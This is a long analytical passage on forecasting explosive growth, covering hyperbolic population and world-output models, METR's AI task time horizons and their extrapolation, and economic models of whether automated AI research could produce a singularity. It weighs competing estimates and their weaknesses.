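Later data show how much the predicted date depends on the period fitted. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, used estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that no single hyperbola fits them. Growth was roughly exponential until about 3000 BCE, then accelerated slowly until around 1693 along a curve that reaches infinity in 3130. It then followed a much steeper curve that reaches infinity in 2030, on which a population of the same size grows about four times as fast. Yakovenko attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. A forecaster who fitted the earlier curve in 1690 would therefore have predicted a date about 1,100 years later than the one from the later data. This is hard to reconcile with the claim about Charlemagne, although Yakovenko's equation and data are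 different.

Forecasts can also err in the other direction. In Nautilus, Birchenall gives the example of an observer in 200 BCE who extends the growth that followed the start of farming and forecasts that population will reach today's size by the year 1000. Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* reports his general criticism that von Foerster treated temporary demographic changes as timeless laws. In the same article, the demographer Dalkhat Ediev says that the model agrees extraordinarily well with the data from 1600 to the middle of the twentieth century. Both can be right, because the pattern could have held for those 350 years and still been temporary.

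Yakovenko's own forecast keeps the hyperbola but rounds off its top, so that population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then falls symmetrically. The date of the peak comes from the old singularity, and the forecast takes no account of how many women are of childbearing age or how many children they have. United Nations demographers, who do model births and deaths, expect a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Popular Science already puts the population at around 8.3 billion. The World Bank figures that Yakovenko fitted run slightly lower, so population may not have passed his peak in that series, but growth would have to stop very soon for him to be right.

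### World output as one hyperbola

Economists derived hyperbolic growth from the feedback loop between people and ideas that Davidson describes. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Michael Kremer assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. He also adopted Malthus's assumption that population grows until income per person falls back to near subsistence. Together, these assumptions imply that the population's growth rate is proportional to its size. Ord reports that Kremer found roughly this relation in population estimates for the last million years.

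Kremer also ran a test that did not depend on the shape of the curve. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the landmass of Eurasia and Africa. If people are the source of ideas, the regions with more people should have developed faster while they were apart. When European ships reconnected them around 1500 and later, the Eurasian and African landmass was the most developed and Tasmania was near the bottom, as expected. This is better evidence for the mechanism than a good fit is, although a handful of regions is too few to estimate r precisely. Kremer did not use his model to predict a date. He extended it so that families have fewer children once incomes are high enough, which removes the singularity in population.

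In *Finite-Time Singularity in the Dynamics of the World Population, Economic and Financial Indices* (2001), Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette found that population and economic output were both compatible with a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. They knew that population growth had already peaked, and took this as a sign that the world had begun a transition to a new regime.

The margin of ten years measures how far noise in the data could move the date, assuming the equation is right. Yakovenko reports that when Johansen and Sornette fixed the date of the population singularity in advance and fitted the power of 1/(t* − t) to the data, a date of 2030 gave a power of 0.88, 2040 gave 1.01 and 2050 gave 1.14. Yakovenko considers all three close enough to 1, given the scatter of the data. Figures up to 2000 were therefore not enough to distinguish between dates twenty years apart,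 even assuming that a singularity existed. The 1960 paper's margin of 5.5 years had the same weakness. Neither margin includes the chance that families will change their behaviour.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) builds randomness into the growth process itself. Unlike the models discussed so far, in which observations scatter around a smooth path, Roodman's lets chance events change the size of the economy, and later growth depends on the new size. A century of unusually fast growth leaves a larger economy, which speeds up growth in the next century as well. Roodman fitted the model to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and used it to simulate many futures. The median year in which simulated output became infinite was 2047.

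This was an improvement because it gives a spread of dates and lets a forecaster measure how surprising each stretch of history was. Growth in the Industrial Revolution was faster than the model would have predicted from earlier data, and growth in recent decades was slower. On a smooth hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2047, output grows by about 5% in 2026 if r is 2 and by nearly 10% if r is 1.5, whereas world output has been growing by about 3% a year, apart from a fall in 2020 and a rebound in 2021.

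A model with random shocks treats years of slow growth as bad luck, so they push back its median date but don't refute it. That is reasonable for a few years, but it makes the model hard to test before the 2040s, and bad luck is a weak explanation for slow growth that has lasted since the 1970s. Davidson's explanation, that higher output stopped leading to faster population growth, seems better. If that is right, a fit to ancient data is relevant to the future only if something restores that feedback.

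### World output as a few sudden jumps

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson fitted two million years of world output with a few periods of steady exponential growth. Output doubled in more than 200,000 years in the hunting economy and in about 900 years in the farming economy. In the industrial economy, it doubles in on the order of ten years. In each period, the economy grew about a hundred times faster than in the one before and became a few hundred times larger before the next period began.

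Steady growth with jumps and continuous acceleration could both fit the data, as Hanson's own round numbers show. If "a few hundred" is taken as 300, the growth rate rises a hundredfold each time output rises 300-fold. On average, the growth rate then rises with output to the power 0.8, because 300^0.8 is about 100. That is the equation with r = 1.8, whose solution is a hyperbola. On a chart of growth rate against output, with both on logarithmic scales, the hyperbola is a straight sloping line and Hanson's history is a series of steps with the same average slope. Telling them apart requires many accurate estimates from the middle of each step. For most of the past there is one estimate every few centuries at best, so a change that took a hundred years can fall between two estimates and look gradual.

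The two readings lead to very different forecasts. If growth follows a hyperbola, it should already be rising, and it should pass 5%, 10% and 20% before going higher, which would give people years of warning. On Hanson's account, growth stays at the industrial rate until a new period begins, then rises a great deal in a short time. If the next period is again a hundred times faster, output would double in about five weeks. Decades of steady 3% growth count against the hyperbola, but they are what one would expect in the middle of one of Hanson's periods.

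Hanson thought a new period might appear within a century, but said his evidence for this was weak. There have been only two transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, which are too few to put much trust in a pattern. His best fit also made the change to industry smoother than the change to farming, so it is uncertain whether such transitions are even sudden. But the staircase model has an advantage over the hyperbola because it doesn't treat the lack of acceleration since the middle of the last century as an accident.

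In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel doubts that the ancient data can support either forecast. He argues that the figures for early population and output are often little better than guesses, and that the evidence for a smooth link between the size of the economy and its growth rate is weak. A few one-off changes, above all the Industrial Revolution, could account for most of the acceleration. Nobody recorded output in 5000 BCE, so compilers of the long series mostly multiply a population estimate by an assumed income near subsistence. The early output series is therefore largely the population series in different units, and its fit to a hyperbola adds little evidence beyond what the population series already provides.

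Yakovenko's result gives Garfinkel's staircase some support, since it shows a visible change of regime near the start of industrialization. The support is only partial, because growth accelerates both before and after the change. At most, this record probably shows that growth rates have risen enormously at least twice, and that people living before each rise could not have predicted its date by extrapolating a curve.

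### The length of tasks that AI can complete

For AI, the data are much better but cover a much shorter period. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve to its success rate, which falls as the human time rises. The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. A one-hour horizon therefore means that the model has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

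The time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR projected from this trend that it would reach tasks of a month within about five years. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, revised the tasks and estimates. The new estimated doubling time was 207 days over 2019–2025, but only 89 days on data since 2024.

Later measurements provide a check on both rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, has a horizon of one hour in the January table. Thirteen months of growth from there gives just under four hours at a doubling time of 207 days, and about 22 hours at 89 days. METR's spring 2026 measurement for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. The older trend was much too slow over this period, while the newer one was about right or slightly fast. This compares only two selected models, and METR later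 lowered the January values for recent models by up to a fifth when it corrected its method. But at an 89-day doubling time, a cut of a fifth equals only about a month of progress.

The choice of rate matters a great deal for longer tasks. A full-time worker puts in about 2,000 hours a year. Going from 16-hour tasks to 2,000-hour tasks takes almost exactly seven doublings, or 3.9 years at the slower rate and 1.7 at the faster one. Both figures assume that the doubling time now stays fixed. It has just fallen by more than half, so a forecaster has to decide whether 2024 brought a one-time shift to faster exponential growth or whether the doubling time is still falling. Hanson's and Roodman's readings of world output differ in the same way.

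*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, predicted fast progress in large part because of the second possibility. Its timeline model included an exponential version and a superexponential one, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The table shows how much this 10% reduction changes a forecast that starts at 16 hours.

| First doubling takes | 2,000 hours, constant doubling time | 2,000 hours, each doubling 10% shorter | Infinite horizon, each doubling 10% shorter |
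|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 3.9 years | 2.9 years | 5.7 years |
| 89 days | 1.7 years | 1.3 years | 2.4 years |

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the effect is modest at first. Three doublings take 2.71 times as long as the first, instead of 3 times, and a couple of unusually good or bad models could hide that difference. But the lengths 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10, so the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time. In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, this reduction corresponds to an r of only about 1.15.

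The forecasters argued for some upward bend. If AI systems ever do tasks of every length at least as reliably as skilled people, their time horizon on this measure has no upper limit. An exponential curve is finite at every date, so anyone who expects such systems by some date must expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially at some point before then. The forecasters also suggested that the skills needed for very long tasks overlap. A system that can manage a one-month project may need few extra skills to manage a two-month one, whereas going from one minute to two could require new ones.

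This is a decent reason to expect the doubling time to fall eventually, but it isn't evidence that the fall has begun or that each doubling should be 10% shorter than the last. A critic who writes as titotal made this objection at length in *A Deep Critique of AI 2027's Bad Timeline Models* (2025), and added that the superexponential curve gives almost the same date whatever horizon it starts from. To check this, suppose today's systems had a horizon of one minute instead of 16 hours, and the first doubling again took 207 days. With constant doubling times, they would reach 2,000 hours 5.6 years later. With each doubling 10% shorter, they would reach it only 1.8 years later, and the date at which the horizon becomes infinite wouldn't change at all. A forecast this insensitive to how good current systems are depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

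The same group later replaced the calculation with the AI Futures Model (2025), in which the horizon depends on effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it) rather than directly on the date. This removes one weakness, since the passage of time does not in itself improve AI systems, and a slowdown in investment or research now also slows the horizon's growth. But the new model still has a setting for how much less effective compute each doubling of the horizon needs than the one before, and much of that setting is a matter of judgement because the data available so far do not fully determine it.

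More measurements would normally help to settle it, but they have become harder to get. The longest tasks in METR's set take people 16 hours, and Ord notes that METR explicitly says the set can't be used to estimate horizons beyond that. The exponential and superexponential forecasts in the table both begin at 16 hours, so the tests stop where the curves start to separate. Writing longer tasks is possible but slow and expensive, because somebody has to be paid to spend weeks on each one to find out how long it takes.

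### An infinity that would do no harm

The doomsday curve was bound to fail by November 2026, because population can't become infinite. A time horizon, however, can be infinite. Ord compares it to the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a machine runs before something goes wrong. That time is infinite if the machine becomes perfectly reliable, which means it gets 100% of its tasks right.

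If an AI agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of a task, a 50% horizon of 16 hours means a success rate of 95.8% on one-hour tasks. Suppose the hourly risk then falls linearly to zero over three years.

| Time from now | Success on a one-hour task | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.8% | 16 hours |
| 1 year | 97.2% | 24 hours |
| 2 years | 98.6% | 48 hours |
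| 2 years 11 months | 99.9% | 576 hours |
| 3 years | 100% | infinite |

The right-hand column is an exact hyperbola with r = 2, the same shape that von Foerster fitted to population. The middle column describes the same agent, but it improves steadily by about 1.4 percentage points a year. Real agents can notice and repair their mistakes, so the risk is unlikely to be the same in every hour, but the example shows that the horizon can have a singularity even when nothing else grows explosively. Physicists call this kind of infinity a coordinate singularity because it comes from the choice of measure and disappears under a different one.

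Whether progress counts as accelerating can also depend on the choice of scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved in roughly a straight line on the Elo scale, the usual rating system. Elo is the logarithm of a player's strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. The same progress is exponential when measured by strength. Taking logarithms can turn superexponential growth into growth that isn't superexponential, but it can't remove a singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit.

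An infinite METR horizon would mean only that a system was perfectly reliable, at any task length, on the kinds of task in the test set. Ord points out that such a system could still be worse than people at learning on the job, learning from few examples or creative work, and that other systems might do the same tasks with far less computing power. He also thinks a rising horizon is unlikely by itself to shorten generation times quickly, because it measures the length of task a system can handle, not how fast the system works.

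## Models in which research speeds up research

The equation dA/dt = kA^r does not explain where r comes from. Most economists who apply it to AI derive r from an equation for research that Charles Jones proposed in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995):

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is again the level of technology, L is the amount of research effort (in the simplest version, the number of researchers), and δ is a constant. The power λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.5 if λ is 0.6, because some researchers repeat one another's work. The power β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the growth rate that a fixed team can achieve falls by a factor of 2^β.

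The growth rate of A is δL^λ A^(−β). It stays constant only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, which gives

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of L

If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year and λ/β is 0.3, technology grows by 0.3% a year in the long run. With a fixed number of researchers, technology keeps improving but its growth rate falls toward zero. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth theory because research inside the model causes growth, but the long-run rate depends on how fast the research workforce grows, which the model takes as given.

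Cunningham and colleagues call λ/β the return to research. While growth is steady, forecasters can estimate this ratio by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort, without knowing λ or β separately. The method stops working if growth accelerates, so any estimate has to come from before the acceleration they are trying to predict.

### AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips

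Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and that the laboratory's stock of chips, C, stays fixed. Let A measure how efficiently the software uses the chips. If A doubles, the laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers on the same hardware, so L = CA. Jones's equation becomes

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the power-law equation with k = δC^λ and r = 1 + λ − β. When λ is greater than β, r is above 1 and A reaches infinity on a fixed date. Each improvement then makes room for more AI researchers, which speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of new ideas slows it down. A larger stock of chips makes everything happen sooner but doesn't affect whether λ exceeds β.

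In the table, λ is 0.6 on every row, and A starts at 1 with a growth rate that would triple it in a year.

| β | λ/β | r | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 8 years | A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 80 | 550 | never |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 243 | 6,561 | never |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2,900 | 1.5 billion | year 9.1 |

A change of 0.1 in β in either direction turns steady exponential growth into a slowdown or a singularity. After a year, the top and bottom rows differ by only about 13%, and published estimates of how fast AI software improves disagree by much more than that. (Many papers use the letter r for λ/β instead of for the power of A. The two are above 1 in the same cases but usually differ in size, as the bottom row shows.)

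The result also depends on what the AI researchers work on. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) considers a laboratory that moves some of its automated workforce from improving AI to other work, such as safety or oversight. Moving a constant share only delays the date at which capability becomes infinite. With λ/β at about 1.39, a share that rises with capability, to 47% when A is ten times today's level and 85% when it is a thousand times, is enough to replace the singularity with exponential growth. A company could therefore prevent the explosion by reassigning its AI researchers, even if the values of λ and β would otherwise produce one.

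### Counting researchers who differ in ability

The step L = CA treats all AI researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this lets quantity substitute for any level of quality. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. If he is right, running more copies of a model won't make up for its inability to do some part of the research.

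Tadepalli separates efficiency, the research output that AI gets from a unit of computing power on tasks it can do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. People do the rest. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily extra work on some tasks makes up for missing work on others. When σ is below 1, the extra work is a poor replacement. Tadepalli uses 0.61 for research tasks. In his model, if AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited computing power raises research output to at most about six times what the same people would produce alone. The limit is about 370 times if AI can do 90% of the tasks, and about 134,000 times if it can do 99%.

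The limit on the pace of research can keep rising even if AI never does every task, and how fast it rises depends on how fast the human share of tasks shrinks. Tadepalli shows that a sustained explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, and that very fast progress in one can't compensate for slow progress in the other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit the pace, and if only capability improves, the laboratory has to spread the same computing power over more and more tasks.

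This improves on counting copies, but he assumes that a 1% rise in technology always shrinks the human share by the same percentage. If the last few tasks are much harder to automate than the ones before, the limit stops rising. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025), a different economist from Charles Jones, tries to quantify what he calls the "marginal returns to intelligence", the gain in research from more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite him for the point that bottlenecks make each extra unit of computing power less useful if computing power for AI researchers grows out of proportion to human labour.

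### Fields of research that help one another

A single A also leaves out how progress in one field can help research in another. For example, better software can help design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several sectors as an innovation network, in which research and automation in one sector raise the productivity of research in the others. They call superexponential growth "explosive" whatever its speed.

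Their network contains two kinds of feedback. In the technological loop, progress in one research sector speeds up progress in another, which in turn speeds up progress in the first. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes superexponential if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

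Cunningham and colleagues express the condition using a matrix, a square table of numbers. Each number is the percentage by which a 1% rise in one sector's technology raises yearly progress in another sector or in the same one. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a measure of the combined strength of all the loops, is above 1.

Suppose a model includes only software and chips, and a 1% gain in either field raises that field's own yearly progress by 0.7%, so that growth in each would slow down without the other. If a 1% gain in software also raises yearly progress in chips by x%, and a 1% gain in chips raises yearly progress in software by y%, the dominant eigenvalue is 0.7 + √(xy). With x and y both at 0.2, it is 0.9 and growth slows. With both at 0.4, it is 1.1 and growth accelerates. A strong effect in one direction can also make up for a weak one in the other. For example,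 with x at 0.9 and y at 0.15, the eigenvalue is about 1.07. If either effect is zero, the eigenvalue stays at 0.7.

This helps explain why a little automation outside software can matter. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in the other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

The simulation makes the strongest possible assumption about software, full automation from the start, even though the 5% sounds cautious. The six years therefore exclude the time it takes to reach full automation, which may be the hardest part to forecast. The simulation is also calibrated to trends in AI progress from a period when companies were rapidly adding staff and chips. If gains from the extra chips are counted as gains from better research methods, the loop will look stronger than it is.

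Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result as long as task automation advances fast enough. Tadepalli's condition on the human share follows the same logic. Even if people always have to do some tasks, those tasks hold research back less and less as their share shrinks. In such a model, the speed at which the human share shrinks matters more than its final size, but a forecaster has to assume that speed for tasks that AI can't yet do.

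The economic loop also works more slowly than the software loop, because somebody has to turn money into chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues left it out of their calculation partly for that reason. In their version of the theory, the strengths of the loops add up, and the total must exceed 1. If software research had a strength of 0.8, economic feedback would need to supply more than 0.2. One economic loop needs no improvement in algorithms, since a company can sell a more capable model and use the revenue to buy the compute to train a still more capable one. Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that this already happens at AI companies, even though its effect on GDP is still small.

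### A ceiling on how much research can happen at once

With λ at 0.6, a million times as many researchers make progress about 4,000 times as fast. If a team of engineers needs a year to double a factory's productivity, a team a million times as large should need a little over two hours. Jones's equation allows this because λ stays the same however large L becomes.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks this is the wrong way to extend the equation, because there is a limit to how much research effort people can put to use at any given moment. He is head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI and one of Cunningham's co-authors. His example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible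 improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Better tools might make this process much faster later.

He therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. One example is software that lets a team of AI agents share a project. Whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology, limits how much research gets done.

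The outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the number of effective researchers, the standard result survives.
- If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technological frontier, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

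The bottom row of the earlier table, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, illustrates all three cases. Suppose the number of researchers who can usefully work at once rises in proportion to A^p, and this ceiling applies from the start. The power r is then 1 + λp − β. If p is 1, r is still 1.1 and the singularity comes after 9.1 years. If p is 0.9, r is 1.04 and the singularity comes after about 23 years. If p is 0.83, r is 1 and there is no singularity. A forecaster who knew λ and β exactly could therefore still be wrong about whether there will be an explosion.

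Past data are unlikely to reveal p. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually limited progress more than any difficulty in using them together. If so, the ceiling had little effect on those data, and a curve fitted to them can't show where it is. Automation could make the ceiling matter for the first time, which would be a structural break even if λ and β never changed.

More chips would not let a laboratory run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result, because there are far too many possibilities. A model with 10 trillion parameters, each limited to two values, could take 2^(10 trillion) forms. More chips allow more experiments at a time, but they don't make each one shorter, and some steps have to wait for earlier ones. Ord's generation time imposes a similar limit on the whole loop. The researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid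 duplicating one another's work.

AI systems that do research should find some of this easier than people do. A new copy starts with everything the others know, needs no years of education, and can share code and experiment logs directly. Trammell expects that switching from people to AI could bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. He also accepts that AI could speed up research without adding researchers, since individual systems could become more intelligent and presumably won't leave to found competing companies. But copies of one model currently tend to make the same mistakes, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

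His argument shows that a parameter is missing, but not that it is small. To measure it, he proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient to train. The fixed time limit would help separate the effect of crowding from the effect of ideas getting harder to find over a longer project. Researchers could also test whether better coordination tools let groups grow larger before extra agents stop helping. This seems well worth doing, but NanoGPT trains quickly, and a group that works well on it might still spend most of its time waiting if each experiment took weeks.

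### Whether AI labour can replace computing power

An AI that does research uses computing power to think, and usually needs more of it to run experiments. Even if a million such AIs could coordinate perfectly, they might not have enough chips to test their ideas. Economists who study AI research disagree about the extent to which more or better thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

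The elasticity of substitution, σ, also determines this. The table shows total research effort as AI labour grows while computing power for experiments stays fixed. Labour and experiments start with equal weight, and research effort starts at 1.

| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with a million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 |

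If σ is 0.5, research effort can at most double, and growth slows for any β above 0. If σ is 2, effort eventually becomes almost proportional to labour, so the condition for a singularity is still λ > β. If σ is 1, a 1% rise in labour raises research effort by only about 0.5%, and the condition becomes λ/2 > β. The values λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, which gave a singularity in the ninth year, now give r = 0.8, so growth slows.

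The evidence so far doesn't show which row is closest to the truth. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two more of Cunningham's co-authors, estimated σ from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. A company might spend this heavily on experiments because they are indispensable, or because people are expensive and experiments save their time. In the second case, it could run fewer experiments later if AI made good judgement less expensive.

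Cunningham and colleagues want laboratories to give randomly chosen teams different amounts of staff and computing power. This would be expensive, so they suggest using AI labour instead of people. An even cheaper method is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

Those who expect substitution to be easy can point to research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. A researcher who avoids half the useless experiments learns about as much as one who runs them all on more chips. *TasteVal* (2026) measures this skill in AI systems and compares them with human experts. It measures general ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In recent models, the extra computing power that better taste is worth has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index.

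If that figure replaces the roughly 8 points in one of the AI Futures Model's parameter sets, better taste alone produces a singularity in 88% of simulations, up from 51%. The 88% result depends on the recent rate continuing throughout the forecast. This is a strong assumption, because there must be some best choice of experiment, and nobody knows how far today's systems are from it.

Training compute could also become a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues report that progress in algorithms has largely favored large models, so some improvements help little without enough computing power. They give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. If training compute is fixed at 10, raising algorithmic quality from 1 to 10 lifts capability from 10 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. In that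 case, even brilliant AI researchers could not increase capability further without more computing power.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues draw their models as diagrams in which each arrow from one quantity to another is labeled with an elasticity, the percentage change in the second quantity when the first rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives the loop's strength. The basic AI model has two loops. Better algorithms make the next improvement harder or easier to find, and they also produce more capable AI, which helps to find it. Progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1.

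The authors stress that the sum can change over time. If a model needs two kinds of computation, each accounting for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them, progress may speed up at first, but overall efficiency can at most double, even if the cost of that half falls to zero. They call this a growth spurt. Acceleration could also be limited to narrow skills that are easy to check, such as optimising code, while AI's usefulness in the rest of the economy improves at the same pace as before.

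To find out whether the loop is strong enough today, they multiply three numbers:

- The return to research (λ/β) comes out at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the amount of research effort have both roughly tripled every year.
- A 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points to the ECI score, which is equivalent to about 4.5 points for each doubling of efficiency.
- The remaining number, the extra research effort that comes with one more ECI point, is almost unknown, so they work out how large it would have to be. The answer is about 15%.

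They then compare this threshold with experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the older model came out in early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported that they are about four times as productive with AI. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point, well below the 15% threshold. To reach it, research effort would have had to rise about twelvefold.

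The fourfold figure probably overstates the gain, as Cunningham and colleagues say. It also describes the productivity of people, who are only one input to research. If labour has a fixed weight of one third and nothing else changes, a fourfold gain in their productivity raises total research effort by only about 60%, or roughly 3% per point.

However, the conclusion that feedback is too weak is less certain than it looks, because the threshold depends on the return to research. The next table repeats the calculation with four of the estimates of algorithmic progress collected in the paper, assuming that research effort triples every year. The two lower estimates cover only pretraining, and the two higher ones cover all of AI development.

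| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Rise in research effort needed over 16 ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 19-fold |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 12-fold |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 9-fold |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 3.2-fold |

If the highest estimate is right, a true fourfold rise in research effort would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but a twofold rise would not. The average over 16 points could also hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would have been about 17% a point, above even the original threshold. The authors think the effect is growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. In a separate note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

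Better evidence on the current speed-up would help, because most of what exists comes from organisations with a stake in the answer. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. METR doesn't sell AI models, but it employs Cunningham and helped to fund the paper, so the survey and the paper are not independent. The fourfold estimate comes from Anthropic's staff, and Anthropic sells the product they were rating. Anthropic also reports that its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code is not the same as more progress, particularly if AI writes longer programs or makes it easier to try things that fail.

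Anthropic has also compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in AI research. Its 2025 models did better than the people half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. This comparison is more relevant to the theory than a count of lines of code, but Anthropic ran it itself. OpenAI, which has a similar commercial interest, reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This shows that OpenAI finds the work worth paying for, and it means that research effort may now be growing much faster than the threefold rate in the calculation. Faster growth in effort would lower the return to research unless algorithms have improved faster too.

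Tadepalli's result is closer to borderline. He estimates a return of 3.45 for capability, using METR's time horizons, and 1.07 for efficiency. Both must exceed 1 for an explosion, and either could fall short, since the 95% intervals run from 0.60 to 8.22 and from 0.45 to 2.52. When he draws the inputs at random from their likely ranges, an explosion follows in 49% of cases. This is compatible with the finding that feedback is too weak at present, because his condition describes the eventual outcome if capability and efficiency keep improving at constant elasticities. His model also omits any shortage of computing power for training or experiments, and including one would probably lower the 49%.

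His most useful result may be that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion happens in none of the fifth of his simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten, and the companies that train the largest models hold most of the data that could narrow the range.

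## How slow tasks hold back total output

Even if AI research speeds itself up, the rest of the economy may not follow. Jones points out in "A.I. and Our Economic Future" that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Radiology is a more everyday example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because computers would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. Jones attributes this to the many other tasks radiologists do besides reading scans.

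Economists call this the O-ring theory, after the rubber seals that failed in cold weather and destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Kremer, who also built the population model, turned the idea into a theory of economic development in 1993. Conversable Economist compares it to a car in which some parts could probably stand 300 miles an hour, but the parts that couldn't limit the top speed.

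### What unlimited software would add

How much a slow task matters depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which also appeared in the models of research. For a whole economy with two groups of tasks, the usual production function is

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ)

Y is total output, Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each group of tasks, and α₁ and α₂ are fixed weights. When σ is below 1 the exponent is negative, so the more there is of a task, the smaller its term becomes. With σ = ½ the exponent is −1 and the equation becomes

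1/Y = α₁/Y₁ + α₂/Y₂

The same arithmetic applies to journey times. If a one-hour drive includes half an hour on a motorway, making the motorway infinitely fast would cut the drive to half an hour and double the average speed. Any further gain would require faster streets at either end.

Now suppose the first group accounts for a share s of output, and its supply becomes unlimited while everything else stays fixed. In a competitive market, s is also that group's share of the right-hand side of the production function. As Y₁ grows without limit its term goes to zero, and a fraction 1 − s of the right-hand side is left. Solving for the new level of output gives

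new output ÷ old output = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

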